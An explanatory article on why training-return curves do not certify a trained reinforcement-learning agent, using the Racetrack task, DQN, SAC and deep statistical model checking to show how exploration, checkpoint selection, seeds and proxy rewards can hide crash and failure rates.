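# Why training returns do not certify a reinforcement-learning agent, and how statistical evaluation after training tries to

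## Agents, returns and the Racetrack example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The program acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. Unlike in supervised learning, it is not given the right answer for each situation. Researchers have produced strong players of Atari games, chess and Go this way. The usual evidence that such a program has learned its task is a plot of its scores during learning, but this plot is a weak guide to how the finished program will behave. Other methods therefore test the program after learning has stopped, by running it many times and analysing the results statistically.

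The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), divides every reinforcement-learning problem into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a single number. Even a robot's motors and sensors count as part of the environment. So does the calculation of the reward, even when it happens inside the robot, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it.

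A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. It can be a lookup table, but in deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. Many authors use "agent" for the learner at any stage of training. Here it means one trained policy with fixed weights, not the algorithm that produced it.

### The Racetrack problem

Racetrack began as a game on squared paper. The player draws a track with a start line and a goal line, then steers a car from one to the other in as few moves as possible without hitting a wall. *Learning to act using real-time dynamic programming* (Barto, Bradtke and Singh, 1995) introduced track shapes that researchers still use. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) tested deep statistical model checking on three of them, named Barto-small, Barto-big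 and Ring. This method simulates a fixed agent many times and puts an error bound on the result.

The car's state consists of its position (x, y) on the grid and its velocity (dx, dy) in cells per step, all integers. An action is an acceleration (ax, ay) whose components are each −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine actions. The car adds the acceleration to its velocity and then adds the new velocity to its position. Speed changes by at most one unit per step in each direction, so a car moving at five cells per step needs five steps to stop, covers another ten cells on the way, and must start braking early to avoid hitting a wall.

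The road is also slippery, so on each step there is a 20% chance that the chosen acceleration has no effect and the car keeps its old velocity. A driver who brakes at the last possible moment will therefore hit the wall at least one time in five.

A run is one complete drive. It ends in a crash if the car leaves the grid or its path from the old cell to the new one touches a wall, and in success if the path touches a goal cell. The simulator has to check the path as well as the landing cell, since a fast car could otherwise jump over a wall between two steps. Earlier models set the number of points to check by the horizontal speed alone, which left steep moves almost unchecked. Gros and colleagues use the horizontal or vertical speed, whichever is larger.

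A car that never moves would never finish, so the simulation also needs a step limit, which Gros and colleagues set at 10,000. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a widely used software library of simulated environments, distinguishes termination, which depends on the state, such as a crash or a finish, from truncation, which depends only on elapsed time. The difference can change what an agent learns. Crossing the Racetrack goal line terminates the race, so a driver loses nothing by crossing it at a speed that would cause a crash a moment later. When a time limit truncates a race, the learning algorithm estimates the rewards that would have followed, which favours driving that could safely continue.

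Gros and colleagues acknowledge that the problem drastically simplifies driving. The track has no other vehicles, the agent is given the car's exact position and speed, and the weather never changes. Even so, the model of Barto-big, a track of only 30 by 33 cells, has millions of states, because the car can have many different velocities in each cell. The rules also differ between versions, so a crash rate measured under one set of rules need not hold under another. *Assignment 2* (Mukund, 2019), a university exercise adapted from Sutton and Barto's textbook, restricts both velocity components to values from 0 to 4, so the car can never turn back.

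### Rewards, returns and expected return

CPEC's *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, a web page from the German research programme that supported the work, describes the task as reaching the goal with as high a probability as possible while crashing as rarely as possible. A learning algorithm needs the task in numbers, so Gros and colleagues set a reward of +100 for reaching the goal line and a penalty, with values between −50 and −20, for hitting a wall.

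They arrived at these values by experiment. With heavier penalties, the cars learned to stand still or drive in circles. With lighter ones, they tended to crash quickly. A car that stands still scores 0. Ignoring any allowance for time, a car that reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise crashes, with a penalty of 50, scores 100p − 50(1 − p) on average, which is above 0 only if p is greater than one third. With a penalty of 400, p would have to be greater than 80%, so a car early in training that rarely reaches the goal would score better by standing still.

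The score of a run is its return, the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. From time t onwards it is

G_t = R_(t+1) + γ R_(t+2) + γ² R_(t+3) + … = Σ γ^(k−t−1) R_k,

where R_k is the reward at step k, the sum runs from k = t + 1 to the final step T, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. Sutton and Barto give a mathematical reason for discounting: in a task that never ends, a plain sum of rewards can grow without limit, whereas the discounted sum stays finite as long as the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1.

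In Racetrack, where runs do end, Gros and colleagues use a discount factor of γ = 0.99 to encourage short routes. A car that reaches the goal on its 20th step earns 0.99¹⁹ × 100, or about 82.6, while one that takes 40 steps earns about 67.6. Discounting also shrinks penalties, so a crash on the 10th step at −50 counts as about −45.7. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that the discount does not match the Racetrack task as such, but they keep it because the networks learn better with it.

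Since the steering fails at random, the same policy produces different returns on different runs. Its expected return is the mean return over all possible runs, weighted by their probability. For example, a hypothetical policy that finishes on step 20 in 90% of runs and crashes on step 10 in the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 82.6 − 0.1 × 45.7, or about 69.8, although each run returns either 82.6 or −45.7. Training aims to maximize the expected return.

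### From a decision process to a Markov chain

The formal model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, an initial state, and a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state s′ for every state s and action a. Transitions can also have rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For example, two cars in the same cell with the same velocity have the same transition probabilities for any given action, regardless of how they got there.

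Suppose the car is at (5, 5) with velocity (2, 0), and consider the action (1, 0), which accelerates it to the right. With probability 0.8 it lands at (8, 5) with velocity (3, 0). With probability 0.2 the acceleration fails, and it lands at (7, 5) with velocity (2, 0). The MDP defines the outcomes of all nine actions in this way, but it does not specify which action the driver will take.

An MDP therefore has no crash probability until the driver is fixed. On the same slippery track, a reckless driver will crash far more often than a timid one.

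A policy π selects one action, π(s), in each state and rules out the other eight. The result is a Markov chain, a model with states and transition probabilities but no choices, in which the probability of moving from s to s′ is T(s, π(s))(s′). *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022) describes a Markov chain as an MDP with only one action in each state, and calls the chain produced by applying a policy to an MDP "induced". If the policy picks (1, 0) in the example, the car has two possible next states. With two possibilities at each step, 20 steps allow up to about a million different drives, and the chain assigns a probability to each.

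The crash probability and the expected return are now definite numbers. Both depend on the policy and the environment together. A change to the network's weights or a more slippery road can change the chain.

### How training produces an agent

Gros and colleagues trained their Racetrack drivers with deep Q-learning, which estimates q-values. The q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Older forms of Q-learning kept a table with one entry for every state and action, which is impractical for large problems. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one estimated q-value per action. After each move, the program stores the state, the action, the reward r and the next state s′ in a memory. It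 then draws a random batch of stored moves and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. If s′ ends the run, the target is r alone. The batch is random because successive moves are very similar, and learning from them in order is inefficient and can become unstable. The resulting policy takes the action with the highest estimated q-value in each state.

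The Racetrack networks are small, with 5,769 adjustable parameters, including the constant term in each neuron. They take 15 numbers as input: the car's position and velocity, its distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, and three measures of where the goal lies. They have two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and nine outputs, one for each acceleration.

A program that always took the action it currently rated highest might never discover a better one, so training includes exploration, in which the program deliberately tries other actions. Mnih and colleagues had their program choose entirely at random at first, then lowered the share of random choices to 10% over the first million frames of play and kept it there for the rest of the ten million. Even at the end of training, one action in ten was chosen at random rather than by the policy being trained.

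Other sources of randomness include the network's starting weights, the draws from memory and the slippery road. A seed is the number that fixes all this randomness for one training run, so the same algorithm with a different seed produces a different agent. The agent also changes during a run, so engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the policy at particular points in training. One project can easily produce hundreds of agents, and somebody will choose one of them to use.

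The training curve commonly guides that choice. It plots returns during training against the number of training steps or runs, usually as a sliding mean because individual returns fluctuate. *PyDSMC*, a paper by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues on a Python tool for evaluating agents, finds that several influential papers present the curve of a single seed, often with no measure of uncertainty. Other papers average several seeds and add a confidence interval, a standard deviation, or the highest and lowest values.

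A curve of this kind does show a lot about learning. On the Ring map, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues plotted the mean of the last 500 returns for two networks. One began each training run at a random place on the track and reached the goal soon after training started. The other always began at the starting line and first reached the goal at about run 17,000, when it received its first positive reward and its curve rose sharply.

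"After training" here means once the weights no longer change. "Post-training" is a stage in building language models in which developers train an existing model further, often by reinforcement learning. It counts as training here because the weights still change. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a recent textbook, covers learning from human feedback and the training of reasoning models alongside games and control.

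Suppose an engineer plans to deploy the checkpoint from the highest point of a training curve. Its 5,769 parameters and the rules of the track determine exactly how often the agent will crash, but the engineer does not know that rate. What evidence would justify trusting this particular agent?

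## How a training curve misstates an agent's expected return

A training curve can make an agent look better or worse than it is. An engineer who picks the checkpoint at the top of the curve is using the curve's height to estimate that checkpoint's expected return. This would be reasonable if the estimate came from many runs, all of them by that checkpoint, with actions chosen as they will be in use. Training usually breaks all three conditions.

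### Random actions during training

In a hypothetical corridor that takes 30 steps to cross, a policy that picks a safe action at every step never fails when exploration is off. During training, the program replaces 5% of its choices with random actions, and a third of those are fatal. Each step then has a failure probability of 0.05 × 1/3, or about 1.7%, and the probability of surviving all 30 steps is 0.983³⁰, or about 60%. The training curve would level off near 60%, even though the policy always succeeds without the random actions. With 10% random actions, the rate that Mnih and colleagues used for most of their training, it would level off near 36%. A longer corridor would widen the gap, since every step adds another chance of a fatal action.

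Exploration can also make an agent look better than it is. Suppose a second policy takes the agent halfway down the corridor and then stops. With exploration off, the agent never reaches the end. If 5% of its actions are random and a third of those get it moving again, it has an 81% chance of moving again within 100 steps. Its training curve would then include many successes that the finished agent cannot repeat.

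Some algorithms train a random policy, which draws each action from a probability distribution. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced one such algorithm, SAC, in *Soft Actor-Critic*. It trains the policy to collect reward while acting as randomly as possible. To evaluate a policy, they used the mean of its action distribution instead of a random draw. On Ant-v1, a simulated four-legged robot, this generally gave higher returns than the training runs. They note that the mean action is not in general the best one, so the gain is not guaranteed. An evaluation therefore has to choose actions by the same rule the agent will use when deployed.

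Training often changes other parts of the task as well. Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, but evaluated their agents on the unmodified games. The Ring driver began each training run at a random place on the track, so its curve described drives from those places rather than from the starting line.

In *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026), an existing baseline policy makes most of the decisions at first, and control gradually shifts to the policy being trained. One plot shows how often the most recent 75 training runs reached the goal, and its early points mainly measure the baseline policy.

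### Averages over a changing policy

A sliding mean combines returns from many versions of the policy, because the weights change while the runs accumulate. Suppose a policy's expected return has long been 80, and a bad update lowers it to 20. After another 100 runs, the mean of the last 500 returns is still about 68, and it takes 400 more runs to fall to 20. A checkpoint saved soon after the bad update would look nearly as good as one saved before it. The mean also understates the expected return of a policy that is steadily improving. If the expected return rises by 0.1 per run, a mean over 500 runs lags about 25 points behind the current policy.

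A shorter window reduces the lag but leaves fewer returns to average, so the curve becomes noisier. A confidence interval around the sliding mean does not solve the problem, since it treats the returns as samples from one policy when the policy was changing. Fixing the weights removes this trade-off because the engineer can run the same checkpoint as many times as necessary.

*Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the true returns of several sequences of policies with two estimates, one from training runs and one from separate validation runs. The validation estimate followed the true return closely, including its drops. The training estimate was generally smoother and often rose too steadily, so an engineer looking at it could miss a drop.

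Such drops can be large because a small change in the weights can send the agent into quite different states. Mnih and colleagues gave this reason for the noise in their plots of average reward. They also plotted the average Q-value the network predicted for a fixed set of states, and this average rose much more smoothly. A smooth rise in these predictions is some evidence that training is stable, but it does not show that the agent is collecting more reward.

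*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) shows how much results can vary between neighbouring checkpoints. It reports returns with exploration off at 501 checkpoints per training run, for 50 seeds. Over the last 20 checkpoints, the median standard deviation of a single seed's return ranged from 5.1 to 21.0 points for two variants of deep Q-learning in two tasks. For the paper's proposed method, the median was at most 0.6. The variation may combine real changes in the policy with measurement noise, but either way the last checkpoint of a deep Q-learning run could be several points better or worse than its neighbours.

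### Choosing the highest point

Returns also vary between runs of the same agent, so the mean of a few runs is imprecise. For example, in their work on PyDSMC, Gros and colleagues evaluated an agent trained on Half Cheetah, a simulated two-dimensional robot that has to run as fast as possible. The agent's returns had a mean of about 3,247 and a standard deviation of about 1,146. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so for five runs it is about 513, or 16% of the mean.

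Choosing the highest of many noisy estimates adds a further error, which tends to make the chosen checkpoint look better than it is. Suppose 100 checkpoints are equally good, and an engineer estimates the expected return of each from its own independent runs and picks the highest estimate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability that all 100 are below x standard errors is Φ(x)¹⁰⁰, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single one is. This probability is one half at x ≈ 2.46, and on average the highest estimate is about 2.5 standard errors too high.

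For example, if each checkpoint reaches the goal in half its runs and the engineer tests each one 100 times, the standard error is 5 percentage points. The checkpoint with the highest score will appear to succeed about 62% of the time, although its true rate is 50%. With 1,000 checkpoints, the average overstatement rises only to about 3.2 standard errors, so the number of runs per checkpoint matters more than the number of checkpoints.

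On a real training curve the bias is usually smaller than this. Neighbouring points of a sliding mean share most of their runs, so 100 points contain far fewer than 100 independent estimates. Some checkpoints are also truly better than others, so part of the winner's lead can be real, but we can't tell from the winning score alone how much of it is luck.

The remedy is to test the chosen checkpoint again on new runs. Güitta-López, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Knowledge for Robotic Manipulators*, did this with simulated robot arms that had to reach for a mug, a bottle or a cereal box. They trained each agent for 70 million steps and evaluated it every 50,000 steps, for 1,400 evaluations in total. They chose the checkpoint with the highest average return, but every evaluation used the same 40 starting positions, so this could favour a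 checkpoint that happened to suit them. They then tested the chosen checkpoint on 1,000 runs with new starting positions. The larger number of runs also reduces the standard error, which for a success rate near 70% falls from about 7 percentage points with 40 runs to about 1.4 with 1,000.

The second test had easier rules, so it does not show how much the selection had inflated the first score. The arm had to come within 10 cm of the target, compared with 5 cm during training, and its orientation could be further off. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), an audit of agents that navigate grid mazes, also separates selection from testing by selecting checkpoints on validation data and then measuring their success on 64 new maps.

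Selection can bias comparisons between algorithms in the same way. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends that researchers tune an algorithm on one set of games and evaluate it on another, and reports that this practice has become less common. When researchers tune and evaluate on the same games, the settings they choose may suit those particular games.

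### Training and evaluation curves compared

Gros and colleagues measured the combined effect of these errors. After every training step, they ran the current policy separately, without the extra exploration, and used these evaluation runs only to measure performance. PyDSMC computed the mean return and a 95% confidence interval each time, so they could plot an evaluation curve alongside the usual training curve.

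In the clearest comparison, Gros and colleagues trained one agent on Racetrack for five million steps and another on MinigridSafe, a grid-navigation task, for one million, using one seed for each. Both agents used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm. Most of the time, the training and evaluation curves each lay outside the other's confidence interval. When the training curve was highest, the evaluation return was substantially lower than at its own peak, so an engineer who chose a checkpoint by the training curve would have saved the wrong one.

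Gros and colleagues trained ten agents with different seeds on each of three tasks: Racetrack, MinigridSafe and Half Cheetah, for which they used SAC. They compared the average training curve with the average evaluation curve and with the evaluation curve of the best seed. Both evaluation curves differed significantly from the training curve and mostly lay outside the training curve's interval. For Racetrack and MinigridSafe, they also plotted the range between the lowest and highest training returns and concluded that this range gave no insight into the agents' performance.

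The gap between the two averages is better evidence about the training curve than the comparison with the best seed, because the best of ten agents would outperform the average even if every training return were exact. The captions of the ten-seed plots describe the confidence intervals as intervals over the ten seeds, but the text describes them as intervals over the evaluation runs, so it is unclear what they measure. Intervals over seeds would reflect how much agents differ from one another, rather than how precisely the experiment measured the agents it had, which is what intervals over runs would reflect.

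Even the evaluation peak is the highest of many noisy estimates, so the difference between the two checkpoints in the single-seed plots may be somewhat too large. New runs of both checkpoints would correct for this. Gros and colleagues also show the gaps only in plots and don't state their size.

In a footnote, they report searching for cases where the training curve was adequate, which they describe as rare. In some, the training and evaluation curves barely differed, and in others, the checkpoint at the peak of the training curve performed about as well as the best checkpoint. They do not say how many tasks they searched, so the experiments show that training curves can be badly wrong but not how often. An engineer who has only the training curve cannot tell whether it is adequate.

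According to another footnote, evaluating after every training step takes a lot of computation and may be impractical. Gros and colleagues recommend evaluating at regular intervals during training, and again afterwards.

### What the DQN and SAC papers measured

Gros and colleagues also object that even landmark papers, including those on SAC and deep Q-networks (DQN), typically assess agents only through training curves. For DQN they cite a 2015 journal article, but the first DQN paper, by Mnih and colleagues in 2013, used separate evaluation runs. To plot progress, Mnih and colleagues ran the current policy for 10,000 steps with 5% random actions, a smaller share than in training. The average scores in their main results also come from runs with 5% random actions.

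These scores still include some exploration, so they need not match those of an agent that always takes its highest-rated action. Mnih and colleagues included random actions because they were comparing DQN with an evolutionary method whose policies produced the same game every time. That method could succeed by finding one fixed sequence of moves that exploited the game, whereas an agent that makes occasional random moves has to cope with many different situations.

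For the comparison with this method, Mnih and colleagues also listed the best single game that DQN played. On Q\*bert, the best game scored 4,500 and the average was 1,952. On Seaquest, the best and average scores were much closer, at 1,740 and 1,705. They labelled the two kinds of score clearly, but a reader who saw only the best games would overestimate how well the agent usually plays Q\*bert.

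The SAC paper labels its main plots "training curves", but they show returns from separate evaluation runs. In those runs, Haarnoja and colleagues used the mean action for SAC and turned off exploration noise for two comparison algorithms, PPO and DDPG. So the criticism is too broad if it means that these papers reported only returns collected during learning.

For the SAC plots, Haarnoja and colleagues trained five agents per algorithm and evaluated each agent with a single run every 1,000 steps. Each point on a curve is the mean of the five returns, and the shaded band spans the lowest to the highest. Because each agent is run only once per evaluation, the band cannot separate differences between agents from ordinary variation between runs.

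### Evaluating an algorithm or an agent

Averaging returns over seeds is useful for comparing algorithms such as SAC and PPO, because each seed supplies one example of the agents an algorithm might produce. An engineer deciding whether a particular agent is good enough to deploy instead needs to know how that agent would perform across all the runs it might produce.

The two questions require different data. Suppose a researcher trains S agents and runs each one n times. The variance of the overall mean, as an estimate of the algorithm's average performance, is

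σ²_seed / S + σ²_run / (S × n),

where σ_seed is the standard deviation of expected returns between agents, and σ_run is the standard deviation between runs of one agent. More runs per agent shrink only the second term. Suppose success rates differ between agents with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and each agent succeeds in about half of its runs, so that σ_run is 50 points. Ten agents with 100 runs each give a standard error of about 2.2 points. Even with 10,000 runs each, it falls only to about 1.6, because there are still only ten agents. For a single agent, however, the variance is just σ²_run / n, and 10,000 runs give a standard error of 0.5 points. Training more agents would not make that estimate any more precise.

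Researchers have mostly studied the first question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two influential studies. Henderson and colleagues (2018) changed only the seed and obtained learning curves that did not overlap. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found that several widely cited improvements on Atari 100k, a set of Atari games with little training time, disappeared or reversed once they accounted for statistical uncertainty. They recommended the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarter of the runs before averaging, so that a few unusual seeds do not dominate a comparison. The interquartile mean would be a poor guide for an engineer whose agent came from the bottom quarter, because it leaves those runs out.

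More recent work confirms that a handful of seeds is often too few. *CRAX* (2026), which presents a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compares training curves from three seeds with curves from 20. With three, the confidence intervals overlapped for most of training, so it was unclear which method was better. A narrow interval from three seeds can also be a coincidence. On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds because the first three agents happened to perform alike and the next 17 did not.

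*What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning in post-training, calculates how many seeds a comparison needs. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference Δ, the standard formula is approximately

number of seeds per algorithm = 15.7 × σ² / Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With σ at 5 percentage points, a gain of 5 points needs 16 seeds for each algorithm, a gain of 3 points needs 44, and a gain of 2 points needs 99.

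The environments in the test can matter as much as the seeds. *Memory or a Clock?* compares a network with memory to one without. Estimating the difference in their success rates to within 5 percentage points takes 21 seeds if the result only has to hold for the 64 test maps, but 178 if it has to hold for new maps too. No number of seeds is enough to estimate the success rate of the network without memory that precisely on new maps, because the uncertainty from having only 64 maps already exceeds 5 points. Likewise, running a single agent thousands of times on the same 64 maps gives a precise result for those maps but leaves its performance on others uncertain.

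A result based on separate evaluation runs may still not describe any single agent. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) evaluates each policy on 100 separate runs after every stage of training. Its main result for each method averages the last 25 stages and three seeds, so it combines 7,500 runs by 75 different versions of the policy. This reduces noise when comparing methods, but possibly none of the 75 policies has an expected return close to the average.

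The reverse mistake is to treat repeated evaluations of one trained agent as evidence about the training method. Güitta-López and colleagues tested whether their robot arms did better with extra information about the objects. They evaluated each model 30 times with different seeds, with 100 runs per evaluation, and found statistically significant differences. They describe these as evaluations of a model, not as 30 separate training runs. If the seeds changed only the evaluation, the results are strong evidence that one trained agent was better than another, but weak evidence that the extra information would help again with a new training seed.

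## Why a high expected return can hide crashes and failures

Even an engineer who avoids all of these errors and knows that a Racetrack driver's expected return is exactly 67.6 can't tell from that number how often the driver crashes. The return combines how fast the driver goes, how often it reaches the goal and how often it crashes, and many different combinations of these give 67.6.

### Two drivers with the same expected return

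Take a reward of +100 for reaching the goal and −50 for crashing, with γ = 0.99. A cautious driver that always reaches the goal on step 40 has an expected return of 0.99³⁹ × 100, or about 67.6. A faster driver reaches the goal on step 20, which earns about 82.6, but in a share c of its runs it crashes on step 10, which costs about 45.7. Its expected return is

82.6 × (1 − c) − 45.7 × c = 82.6 − 128.3 × c.

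This equals 67.6 when c is about 11.7%, so a driver that crashes in more than one run in nine has the same expected return as one that never crashes.

With a penalty of 20, the lightest that Gros and colleagues used, the penalty lowers the return of a run that crashes by about 18.3, and the faster driver can crash in 14.9% of its runs and still match the other driver's expected return. The penalty makes little difference here because most of the loss from a crash is the goal reward that the car no longer earns. Even with a penalty of 400, the two drivers would have equal expected returns at a crash rate of about 3.4%. Lowering that rate to 1% would take a penalty of about 1,560.

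Other drivers have the same expected return. If 20 steps is the fastest possible time, a return of 67.6 is compatible with any crash rate from 0 to about 18%. A driver at the upper end reaches the goal on step 20 in 82% of its runs and crashes in the rest, but only after hundreds of steps, when discounting has reduced the penalty to almost nothing.

Training that maximizes expected return can favour riskier driving. If the cautious driver could reach the goal two steps earlier by accepting a crash on step 10 in one run out of 100, its expected return would rise from 67.6 to 67.8.

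Setting γ to 1 would remove speed from the calculation, but the expected return still wouldn't determine the crash rate, because some runs reach neither the goal nor a wall. A driver that reaches the goal in 80% of its runs and crashes in 20% would have an expected return of 70, and so would a driver that reaches the goal in 70% and stands still in the other 30%. Gros and colleagues consider the probability of reaching the goal a stronger test than the probability of not crashing, because a driver can avoid crashing by standing still.

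Rare failures are especially hard to see in a mean. The Half Cheetah agent in the PyDSMC paper had a mean return of about 3,247, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±50. About 0.9% of its runs had negative returns. If those returns were just below zero, replacing them with average ones would raise the mean by only about 29 points, which is within the margin of error.

### Rewards chosen to help learning

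The Racetrack reward is a proxy reward, meaning it stands in for what the designer wants. Taken literally and without discounting, it implies that one successful drive makes up for two crashes, which would be unacceptable for a real car.

Designers accept rewards that can hide crashes because the agent has to learn from them, and the cars that Gros and colleagues trained drove badly with both heavier and lighter crash penalties. With lighter penalties, the cars crashed quickly. This was a failure of learning, because a car that always crashes scores below 0, which is worse than standing still.

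Gros and colleagues write that the choice of learning objectives is "governed by learning performance". They chose their penalties because training worked well with them, without considering how many crashes would be acceptable. They note that such tuning is typically separate from the qualities that matter in the application, or at least concerns finer details.

A reward can also give too little weight to part of the task. In *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, a simulated robot has to collect a moving treasure and then drive to a goal. It receives 50 points for the treasure and loses points at every step in proportion to its distance from the goal. It receives no bonus for reaching the goal, although doing so ends the run and stops the losses.

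With this reward, agents trained with SAC collected the treasure in 99.8% of runs but reached the goal in only 11.0%. Agents trained with TD3, a related algorithm, collected it in 99.9% and reached the goal in 31.7%. These figures come from the last tenth of training, so they may include some exploration.

Once a robot is near the goal, the distance penalty adds little incentive to reach it. With γ = 0.99, a robot that circles forever at a distance of 0.1 loses at most 0.1 / (1 − 0.99), or 10 points, compared with the 50 it gained for the treasure. But the reward only partly explains the poor results. When training began with an existing policy that could already reach the goal, the same reward and SAC produced agents that reached it in 85.1% of runs. The paper attributes the poor results to the difficulty of learning from scratch.

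### Averages over starting positions

An expected return often averages over starting positions as well as over chance events during a run. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and V(s) is the expected return from there, the overall expected return is

V = Σ μ(s) V(s).

A success rate is also an average, so it can hide failures in the same way. For example, an agent that always succeeds from 90% of starting positions but only 20% of the time from the rest has an overall success rate of 92%. A user who always starts in the difficult area would see it fail in 80% of runs. Measuring the average more precisely or choosing a better reward would not reveal this. The engineer has to evaluate the starting positions separately, as Gros and colleagues did when they mapped crash probabilities across each track.

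Different starting positions can also make returns incomparable. Gros and colleagues warn against comparing the final training returns of the two Ring drivers, because one was trained from random places and the other from the starting line. Random starts are often closer to the goal, so discounting reduces the goal reward less. The driver trained from random places could therefore have a higher return just because its runs were shorter.

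*Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar problem in simulated robots trained to reach a given position. The training method learns to avoid failures only from whether a failure, such as a fall, has ended the run. In one task, a humanoid robot had to reach its goal without falling or entering hazardous areas. It reached the goal in 68.0% of runs, averaged over five training seeds.

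Li and colleagues also mapped the success rate for each goal position. The robot did better with goals behind it on the right than with goals behind it on the left, although the two areas are geometrically similar. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to uneven exploration during training. Their map shows it only as shading, without a success rate for each side. Here the goal varies and the starting position is fixed, but the average hides the difference in the same way, because the policy receives the goal as part of its input. Someone who mostly sends the robot to goals behind it on the left could see a much lower success rate than 68.0%.

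### What several measurements show together

In the PyDSMC paper, Gros and colleagues show how other measurements can explain a low return. They evaluated an agent on a Minigrid task in which it has to cross a grid from a random cell while avoiding three moving obstacles. Reaching the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × steps / 144, a collision costs 1, and running out of time earns 0. The results were:

| Property | Estimate |
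|---|---|
| Expected return, γ = 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Expected return, no discounting | 0.25 |
| Probability of reaching the goal | 49% |
| Probability of a collision | 0.0 |
| Mean length of a run | 112 steps |

A very different agent could have the same average return. Suppose an agent reaches the goal in 16 steps in about 66% of its runs, earning 0.9 each time, and collides in the other 34%. Its average undiscounted return is also 0.25. An engineer would want this agent to collide less often, whereas the actual agent hardly ever collides and needs to reach the goal more often.

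Gros and colleagues conclude that the agent often stands still until it reaches the step limit. The figures support the part about the step limit. Since collisions contribute almost nothing, the agent earns an average of 0.25 / 0.49, or about 0.51, per success, which corresponds to about 78 steps. If all other runs last the full 144 steps, the mean length is 0.49 × 78 + 0.51 × 144, or about 112 steps, which matches the measured value.

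However, these figures don't show whether an agent stands still or wanders around without finding the goal. Gros and colleagues could have measured, for example, how often the agent changes cells, since PyDSMC lets users define such properties. The distinction matters for retraining because an agent that waits for obstacles to move away may need a different remedy from one that gets lost.

A low return can also hide a good result. Gros and colleagues tested an agent in MountainCar, where a car has to get out of a valley. The agent reached the top in every run, which earns a reward of 100, but its discounted return was only 41.43. Its undiscounted return was 95.12, so most of the shortfall came from discounting over runs that lasted about 81 steps.

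The probability of reaching a goal can also mislead on its own. Li and colleagues compared their method with an existing one on a task where a four-legged robot must reach a goal and then keep its balance until the run ends at 1,000 steps. With the existing method, the robot reached the goal in 87.2% of runs and survived for 422 steps on average. With the new method, it reached the goal in 81.0% of runs and survived for 911 steps. The existing method is therefore better only if the robot doesn't have to stay upright after reaching the goal.

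### Would a better reward or a constraint be enough?

For some properties, designers can avoid these problems by choosing rewards that match exactly what they want. For example, if an agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, its undiscounted expected return is the probability that it reaches the goal.

The expected return must still be measured correctly. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) trained an agent on a simplified version of Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken tries to cross a busy road. The agent receives 1 for crossing, and the run ends when the chicken reaches the other side or a car hits it. During training, the mean reward over 100 runs was 0.78. Gross and Spieker used a complete model of the game to calculate that the trained agent's probability of crossing was 0.70. The standard error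 for 100 runs is about 4.6 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. Even so, an engineer who relied on the training figure would expect too many crossings.

With a reward only for reaching the goal, a crash also counts as no worse than a harmless delay, since both earn 0. Learning can be hard too, because the agent gets no guidance until it happens to succeed, which took one of the Ring drivers about 17,000 runs.

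The same ambiguity can arise when an agent is rewarded only for safety. In Gross and Spieker's Avoidance task, an agent moves around a grid with two moving obstacles and earns 100 for every step without a collision. Its mean return during training was 6,194, or about 62 safe steps. Their model gave an 84% probability of a collision within 100 steps. The mean number of safe steps does not determine this probability. In runs limited to 100 steps, a mean of 62 could come from an agent that always collides after 62 safe steps, or from one that collides immediately in 38% of runs and never in the rest.

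Gross and Spieker argue more generally that rewards cannot express complex safety requirements. The Racetrack example does not need so strong a claim, since a suitable reward can represent either its crash probability or its goal probability. Requirements that depend on the order of events are harder to express. A standard reward depends on the current step, so a rule such as "do not turn back after entering the road" may require the state to record earlier events. In Freeway, the reward for crossing is the same whether or not the chicken turns back on the way.

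Another reply is to keep the reward and add a constraint. In a constrained Markov decision process, the algorithm maximizes the expected return while keeping the expected total of a separate cost below a limit d:

maximize E[return], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d.

If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and there is no discounting, the expected cost is the crash probability. Setting d = 0.05 then limits crashes to 5% of runs, however fast the car is. The faster driver from the first example crashes in 11.7% of runs, so it would no longer be acceptable. This improves on a penalty because the designer can state the acceptable crash rate directly.

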